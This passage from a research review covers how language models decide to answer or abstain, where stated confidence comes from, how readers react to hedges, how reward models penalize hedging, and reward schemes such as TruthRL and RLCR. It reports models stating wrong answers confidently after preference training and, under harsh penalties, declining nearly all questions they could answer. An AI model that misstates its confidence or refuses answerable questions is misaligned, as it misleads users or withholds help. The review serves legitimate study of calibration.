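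Abstaining for lack of knowledge is also hard to change in isolation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reports that steering a model to abstain for one reason, such as missing knowledge, also affected how often it abstained because of ambiguity or safety. An intervention meant to make a model admit ignorance could therefore make it refuse harmless requests more often.

### The commit-abstain circuit

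In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that push it towards answering or abstaining. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They gave the models 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, and half of the questions were unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about unsolved problems or future events, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing.

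For each question $x$, the researchers measured which way the model leaned before it wrote anything:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

Here $z$ is the score the model converts into a token's probability. $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", and $z_{\text{commit}}$ is the highest score among all other tokens. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's full response 97.6% of the time.

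The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one in about four out of five random pairs. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases false commitments.

To find the parts responsible, they shortlisted 72 to 87 attention heads and MLP sublayers in each model and gave each one a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) that scales its output. They first adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates towards 1 and, in a separate run, towards 0. They labelled a part "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open when pushed towards 0, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed when pushed towards 1. They kept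 a label only if the part received it from at least eight of ten random starting points.

The resulting circuit contained 2% to 12% of each model's heads and sublayers. The parts that promote commitment were generally more concentrated in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a tendency to answer, and that the parts that promote abstention then act too late and too weakly to correct it.

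They tested this by multiplying the outputs of the parts that promote abstention. The table shows the rate of false commitments on the half of the questions set aside for testing.

| Model | Unchanged | ×2 | ×3 | ×10 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 28.0% | 22.8% | 31.6% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 24.7% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
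| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25.2% | 20.4% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.0% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 35.1% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 15.5% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 42.3% | 40.9% | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |

Tripling the outputs reduced false commitments in every model, from 30% to 20% on average. At ten times normal strength, five models returned to or near their original rates, and at 1,000 times, all eight models outside the Gemma family did. The two Gemma models kept improving. Models rescale their activations between steps, so an output multiplied by a large enough number outweighs everything else, and multiplying it further changes little. The results at these extremes therefore reveal little about how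 the parts work at normal strength.

Even the improvement at three times the normal strength came with more false abstentions, where a model declines a question it could answer. These rose from 32% to 42%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the overall error rate barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%. The intervention made the models decline more often but no better at distinguishing the questions they could answer from those they couldn't.

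The selection method also casts doubt on the idea that these parts correct errors. Their gates closed because they pushed the model towards answering unanswerable questions more than answerable ones. They may promote abstention overall, but not on the unanswerable questions, where it is most needed. The label "commitment-promoting" is also loose, because switching off the parts it describes changed 32% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way. Switching them off also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, so they seem to carry much of the information about which questions are answerable.

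Nguyen and colleagues found better evidence of an unused signal by training a small classifier to read the circuit. The classifier was right about whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the model's own margin, and it reduced false abstentions from 32% to 13%. A classifier that read randomly chosen parts outside the circuit did no better than the margin. On two new datasets, the gain over the margin shrank to about 7 percentage points, so some of the original gain probably came from quirks of the training questions.

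None of this directly tests questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, such as when an obscure bridge opened. Nguyen and colleagues studied only whether models answer unanswerable questions, and did not measure how often they answer answerable ones incorrectly.

### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that when a prompt asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the model may draw on an assessment it has already made rather than work out a rating at that point. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to choose a confidence category. Steering at the line break straight after the answer, before the request for a rating, changed the rating, but steering at the next token had no effect. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, though the question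 and answer stayed the same.

They also blocked the token before the rating from drawing on other parts of the text. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control test. The model therefore seems to store an assessment at the line break and retrieve it later, but the effects were partial, so it may also use other routes.

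This assessment reflects more than the probability the model assigned to its answer. Measures of that probability explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with less consistent results, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's decision to answer uses the same signal as its stated confidence. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, and recorded both the probability of the chosen option and the model's stated confidence. Then they asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Both measures helped predict when each model abstained, and each added information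 that the other lacked. The correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The decision to answer and the stated confidence therefore depend on overlapping but not identical signals.

Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. However, Kumaran and colleagues built the steering pattern partly from the model's preference for the abstention option, so steering might well have changed the abstention rate even if confidence played no part. The abstentions also did little to screen out wrong answers. The model was right on 59% of the questions it answered when it answered only a third of them, and on 54% when it answered 93%.

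Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence directly with accuracy in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would get a question right, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The activation patterns the two probes relied on had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This is weaker evidence that the models represent accuracy and confidence separately than it seems, because even two random patterns of thousands of numbers usually have a similarity near zero.

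Miao and Ungar also used the first probe to estimate accuracy and steered the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This suggests that the activations contain information about accuracy that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. But some of the gain could come from lowering stated confidence overall, which improves an overconfident model's calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces high stated confidence in wrong answers to a compact circuit, and changing that circuit also improved calibration substantially.

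### Errors that look like knowledge

The strongest evidence against a general signal of ignorance concerns errors like the one about Karpathy. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, where he taught law, and that link can produce both true and false statements.

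The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions each and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer, to separate errors driven by an association with the subject from plain guesses. They classed an error as association-driven if blocking changed the output more than it did on average for right answers. In Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting errors had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven ones. When trained to decline, the model learned to do so for 82% of the questions behind the other errors, but only 33% of those behind association-driven ones.

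Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. That fits the "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which respond to a familiar name whether or not the model has the requested fact. But only 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors involved recall, so a signal of missing recall would still help with most of them. For the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about more often, 29% of errors involved recall.

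A model may also produce useful signals of truthfulness after it has begun to answer. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), these signals depend on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, but come mainly from the answer it has written when it lacks that knowledge. A check made only before the model answers could miss these signals.

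Models often carry a signal of ignorance that their words don't show, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can use it to judge better than the model does when to answer. It is less clear whether the model could use the signal as well without further training. Nearly all the interventions were on models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old. The questions were mostly short, so the results may not carry over to long answers, where a model has to assess dozens of claims as it writes. Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models, so for most popular chatbots they can only infer the causes of confident errors from behaviour.

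## How people read hedges and what preference training does to them

Many models have internal signals of doubt that don't show up in their answers, and preference training is one suspected reason. Hedges make people more careful, which protects them from wrong answers but can also make them less willing to use the system. The reward models that researchers have tested mostly score hedged answers lower, even when the answers are right. It is less certain that this penalty makes chatbots overconfident, because few experiments have tested how it affects the models trained with those reward models.

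### Hedged medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, presented as coming from an AI search engine. Four were right and four were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate whether an answer was right.

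| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mostly because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. People who saw these hedges still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without the AI. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and these effects were not statistically significant.

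The benefit extended to answers without hedges. In the first-person group, people were right on 76% of questions where the AI hedged and 74% where it didn't, compared with 64% in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made people warier of the system in general.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. One participant said it was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust ...". A developer who chose hedges based on how willing people were to use the system would have dropped the ones that helped people most.

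### What explanations convey

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much readers can learn from a model's wording. In its experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 when they saw the models' usual explanations.

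Some participants saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. They were more confident in an answer when the opening sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence and the answer). If raters prefer answers they feel confident in, they may therefore reward length that doesn't help them judge accuracy.

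Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The medical participants could search the web, which probably made the warnings more useful to them.

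### How readers learn what a model's wording means

People tend to rely on an answer without a hedge, even if it doesn't express certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They chose to rely on it about 90% of the time if it began with a booster (a phrase expressing certainty), and nearly 90% of the time if it began with a plain opening such as "The answer is". If it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

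In a follow-up game of 50 rounds, players saw the whole answer and learned after each round whether it was right. They earned 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking the answer up. Each version had 25 new players.

| The AI's wording | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
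| Hedges on five right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

In the last 30 rounds of both versions, boosters marked only right answers and hedges marked only wrong ones. When the wording was reliable throughout, players made good decisions 97% of the time. Unnecessary hedges did more harm than false confidence at first, but players recovered from them completely, while the harm from false confidence lasted longer. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players to remove people who weren't trying.

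Readers' reactions also depend on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports a similar test with bilingual people, 45 each for Japanese, German and French, who judged openings in that language and in English. They relied on strongly worded openings 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o's frequent hedges in Japanese may therefore protect readers less than the same hedges would in English.

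Marking uncertainty in more detail doesn't necessarily help. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at spotting its errors. Showing it for relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

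All these experiments isolate one cue at a time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that real conversations mix many cues, and that conversation records show what users write next but not what they privately believe or later decide.

### From a rater's choice to a model's wording

Preference training uses judgements like these to change a model. Suppose raters compare two answers about when the Mill Lane footbridge opened, "It probably opened in 1934" and "It opened in 1936". The right year is 1934, but the raters can't check it, and 70% choose the unhedged answer because it sounds more knowledgeable. They would choose the unhedged answer just as often if the years were swapped.

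A reward model learns a score $R$ for each answer. In the usual method, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{flat preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{\text{flat}} - R_{\text{hedged}})}}$$

A probability of 70% requires a difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The language model is then trained to produce answers with higher scores, but loses some reward for moving away from its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of this restraint and training finds the best balance, then

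$$\text{new odds of a flat answer} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(R_{\text{flat}} - R_{\text{hedged}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the model originally says 1934 in 60% of attempts and 1936 in 40%, and hedges 80% of the time whichever year it gives.

| Answer | Before training | After training, $\beta = 0.5$ | After training, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It probably opened in 1934" | 48% | 25% | 7% |
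| "It probably opened in 1936" | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| "It opened in 1934" | 12% | 35% | 53% |
| "It opened in 1936" | 8% | 23% | 35% |

The model gives the wrong year 40% of the time throughout training, so its knowledge hasn't changed. But the share of answers that state the wrong year as fact rises from 8% to 23%, or to 35% with a weaker restraint. Training can shift the model toward hedging just as well. If 70% of raters preferred the hedged answer, training with $\beta = 0.5$ would cut flat answers from 20% to about 4%.

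### Hedges in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against hedges in four public datasets of preference judgements. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.9% against 2.7%, so the raters favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. Readers in the capital-city experiment treated plain statements as certain.

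These differences are small, and they don't isolate the effect of the hedge. A writer who hedges may also know less and write a worse answer, which raters could reject for its content.

A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, each followed only by an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Because the openings contained no answers, these scores may not carry over to complete responses.

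### Current reward models and model judges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a cleaner test on five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. On four sets of questions, they compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", filling in the same answer for both. A good reward model should still prefer a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one. If both versions give the same wrong answer, it should prefer the hedged version.

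| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the right answer has a hedge | How often a hedged wrong answer beats the same answer without a hedge | Drop in accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (tested by Zhou and colleagues) | 9 points | 27–39% | −4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 31 points | 2–10% | −2 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23 points | 3–24% | 2 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 23 points | 6–63% | 1 point |
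| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27 points | 1–10% | 1 point |

Accuracy is how often the reward model scores the right answer above a wrong one, and the ranges cover the four sets of questions. The older DeBERTa model penalized hedges the least, so the problem isn't limited to outdated reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B led a popular leaderboard for reward models at the time, but on MMLU it scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time.

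The 63% in the table is an exception that shows what better behaviour could look like. On one set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B usually preferred a hedge when the answer was wrong. It also preferred the right answer without a hedge 85% of the time when it could rank that answer above the wrong one, but only 24% of the time when it couldn't.

To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between each reward model's activations on hedged and unhedged answers, and removed that pattern before the model calculated its score. This almost eliminated the penalty and left average accuracy on a general test of reward models unchanged at 70.1%. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

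Many developers also use language models in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judge models it tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with hedges or boosters, with a larger penalty for hedges. A model trained on such judgements could stop hedging even if no person involved disliked hedges.

### Correcting rewards for stated confidence

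The most direct evidence about trained models comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested stated confidence by adding either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical responses. Reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high confidence scores, whether the response was good or bad.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model on pairs of responses that raters have already compared. It takes the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, gives each a high confidence $h$ and a low confidence $l$, and minimizes the average of

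$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h) - R(y_c,l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l) - R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the response, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and compares this score with a running average $\bar r$. The final reward is

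$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the average is 1.0 and a response scores 1.5, stating 90% confidence raises its reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. For a response that scores 0.5, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.1 and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

Both corrections treat a response that the raters or the reward model favour as correct without checking the facts, so they could teach a model to be confident about 1936 if raters preferred that answer. The reward formula is also flawed because its adjustment is proportional to $s - 0.5$. A model therefore gets the most reward on average by stating 0% or 100%, even if its real chance of being right is 70%. Under the Brier score, it would do best to state 70%.

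The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, averaged over six datasets.

| Training | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, original reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, retrained reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
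| Some prompts ask for confidence, adjusted reward formula | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results on this are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell on four of the six datasets, probably because accuracy rose. For Mistral 7B, calibration error rose on five of the six, but always by less than 2 percentage points.

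Comparing the third and fourth rows is more informative because those runs used the same prompts and training method and differed only in the reward model. With the original reward model, the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Retraining the reward model reduced the calibration error by 9 points. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident, at least when the training prompts include a request for a numerical confidence. It doesn't show how often a biased reward model affects ordinary hedges in the same way. Even the corrected models had an AUROC close to chance, so they had mostly learned to state lower confidence, with little improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones.

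### When hedging goes too far

Preference training doesn't always leave a model with more boosters than hedges. Of the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested, six used significantly more boosters, but Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant 1 used more hedges. This doesn't show that preference training added hedges to either model. The base versions of Llama 2 also used more hedges than boosters, so the chat model's hedging may come from its base model.

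People don't always dislike hedges, as the annotators' preference for *MetaFaith*'s hedging prompts suggests. In the medical experiment, impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's willingness to use the system. A developer could also ask raters to reward appropriate caveats, which would push the model towards hedging.

Too much hedging can lower readers' accuracy, because people also discount right answers when they are hedged. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge on a right answer lowered participants' accuracy from 95% to 83%, while a hedge on a wrong answer raised it from 33% to 48%. If these effects held elsewhere, an impersonal hedge would help readers on average only when the answer had less than about a 57% chance of being right. For first-person hedges, which lowered accuracy less on right answers, the limit would be about 70%. These are rough estimates from eight questions,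 but they show why a model that is usually right shouldn't hedge everything. If 90% of its answers were right, adding an impersonal hedge to all of them would lower readers' accuracy by about 9 points.

In the capital-city game, if the AI hedged every answer, a player who looked up every hedged answer would score zero, so the AI would be useless. Abstention carries a similar risk. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model trained without a penalty for needless abstention became much less accurate on questions it could have answered.

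### Separating the effects of raters, data and optimization

Zhou and colleagues traced overconfidence to preference training partly by comparing three versions of GPT-3. The base version and the version trained on example responses used more hedges than boosters, while the preference-trained version used more boosters. A bias among raters could explain this, but so could a bias that the reward model picked up elsewhere or a change in the training material unrelated to raters.

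An experiment could test why raters penalize hedges by showing them pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge and giving half the raters the correct answer. If the penalty disappeared among raters who had the correct answer, the others were using confidence as a substitute for accuracy. If it remained, raters disliked the hedges themselves.

Researchers could test the effect of the data by training two reward models from the same starting point, one on an existing dataset and one on a copy edited so that hedges are equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The three Skywork reward models shared a training process but started from different language models, and their penalties ranged from 23 to 31 points. The starting model therefore seems to affect the size of the penalty, while the shared process may explain why all three penalties were large.

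Testing the effect of optimization requires keeping the reward model fixed and varying how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the footbridge example, the raters and reward model stayed the same, and 23% or 35% of answers were flat and false, depending only on $\beta$. Other rewards added during training could also affect hedging. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty for long answers removes hedges because they take up words, though it did not test this directly. To test whether the penalty also makes answers sound more certain, researchers could run the same training with and without it and count hedges separately on right and wrong answers.

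## Training that rewards correct answers and admitted ignorance

Raters and reward models can favor a confident falsehood because they often fail to detect the error. Reinforcement learning on checkable questions avoids this problem because a program checks each answer against a known correct one, but the usual reward still encourages guessing. Researchers have tried to discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions, by rewarding accurate statements of confidence, and by fine-tuning models on suitably hedged text. All three methods have worked on short questions with small open models, though the models often gave fewer right answers as a result.

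### What the ordinary reward does

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training therefore reinforces guessing, because a guess has some chance of scoring higher than an abstention, as on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems before reinforcement finetuning and 8% after it. The rate fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, one of which was about facts. The two versions of each model differed only in this training, so the result is stronger evidence than AbstentionBench's that reinforcement learning caused the drop.

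The ordinary reward also does not improve stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the trained model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, meaning it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model with the same accuracy that always said "100%" would get the same figures, because its confidence would never vary and would exceed its accuracy by 37 percentage points.

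Calibration error on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 because the model answered correctly more often. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Penalizing errors but not abstentions

A three-way reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −$L$ for a wrong answer. As in test scoring, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 50% for a penalty of 1, or above 91% for a penalty of 10.

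Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. For each question, the model writes several responses, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If two of four responses about the footbridge give a wrong year and two abstain, the average is −0.5, so training strengthens abstaining. If three give the right year and one abstains, the average is 0.75, so training weakens abstaining. If the reward treated abstentions and errors alike, all four responses in the first group would get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them.

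The training questions came from the CRAG dataset. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without supporting documents, on CRAG and on three datasets not used in training. The abstention rates can be calculated from the other figures.

| Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 6.9% → 25.3% |
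| HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 12.1% → 47.9% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 24.8% → 75.8% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, even on the unfamiliar datasets. But this comparison understates the loss of right answers, because ordinary training would have increased their number. Trained with a two-way reward, the same model averaged 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong across the four datasets, compared with 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong for TruthRL.

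TruthRL did not make the model abstain too often in general. It abstained on only 2.7% of school mathematics problems, which were not in its training, and its accuracy on them rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Rewarding abstention made the model abstain too often. Giving 0.5 points for an abstention raises the confidence threshold for answering to 75%. With this reward, the model's rate of wrong answers on the version of CRAG with documents fell by another 4 percentage points, but its rate of right answers fell by 6.

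### How a harsh penalty can produce blanket abstention

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on difficult competition mathematics. The approximate figures in the table are derived from the published ones.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
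|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 prevented almost half of the errors and reduced right answers by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 prevented most of the remaining errors, but the model declined to answer about a quarter of all the problems that it could have got right. The higher penalty is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good. Under that scoring rule, the model trained without a penalty would score −0.25 per problem, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 would score 0.35.

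Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. At a penalty of 10, the model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but later declined only about 10%. At a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can get stuck like this. Suppose it answers a question with probability $a$, and its answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Training pushes the model towards answering with a strength proportional to

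$$a(1-a)\,\big[p - (1-p)L\big]$$

With a penalty of 10, the expression in square brackets is 0.45 for a question the model gets right 95% of the time, and −7.8 for one it gets right 20% of the time. The hard question pushes the model to abstain about 17 times as strongly as the easy one pushes it to answer. This matters because the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on hard ones can make it less likely to answer any question, including easy ones.

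Once the model almost never answers, the factor $a(1-a)$ makes recovery slow. The push to answer the easy question is 250 times weaker when $a$ is 0.1% than when it is 50%, because the model rarely tries an answer and so rarely earns the reward that would reinforce answering. The usual restraint that keeps a model close to its original behaviour weakens by the same factor, so it doesn't solve the problem.

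Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions held out of training, the median probability of answering fell from about 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run with no reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

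The researchers built this mix to trigger the collapse, but ordinary training data could have the same property. Even with a penalty of 1, most of the models in the first AA-Omniscience results had negative scores, so they would have lost points by answering every question. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL may have avoided the collapse because its training data were easier, for example because they came with documents.

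### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can instead answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with a true probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

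$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, $q$, equals its probability of being right, $p$. If the model is 60% likely to be right about the footbridge, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

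Both parts of the reward are necessary, because with only the Brier part, a model could earn the maximum by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Che and colleagues add that RLCR still gives little incentive to improve on very hard questions, because $p^2$ barely rises when $p$ is close to zero. They recommend weighting correctness somewhat more heavily.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with the ordinary reward on the same HotpotQA questions.

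| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: right | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy, and the rise in AUROC shows that the model did more than lower its confidence uniformly. Discrimination also improved on the other datasets, which included trivia, science and mathematics. But the calibration error on unfamiliar material was still large, at 21 percentage points. The model could also assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

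RLCR doesn't make a model abstain, so someone has to choose a confidence cut-off and discard the answers below it. This lets one model serve users with different tolerances for error. It isn't settled whether using a cut-off works better than training the model to abstain. Che and colleagues favour confidence reports because the model keeps answering during training and can't get stuck abstaining. But their version read the confidence from the model's activations, so it doesn't show that the approach works for confidence stated in text. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their abstaining models scored higher on competition mathematics than an RLCR-style model whenever errors were penalised.

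### Fine-tuning on hedged text

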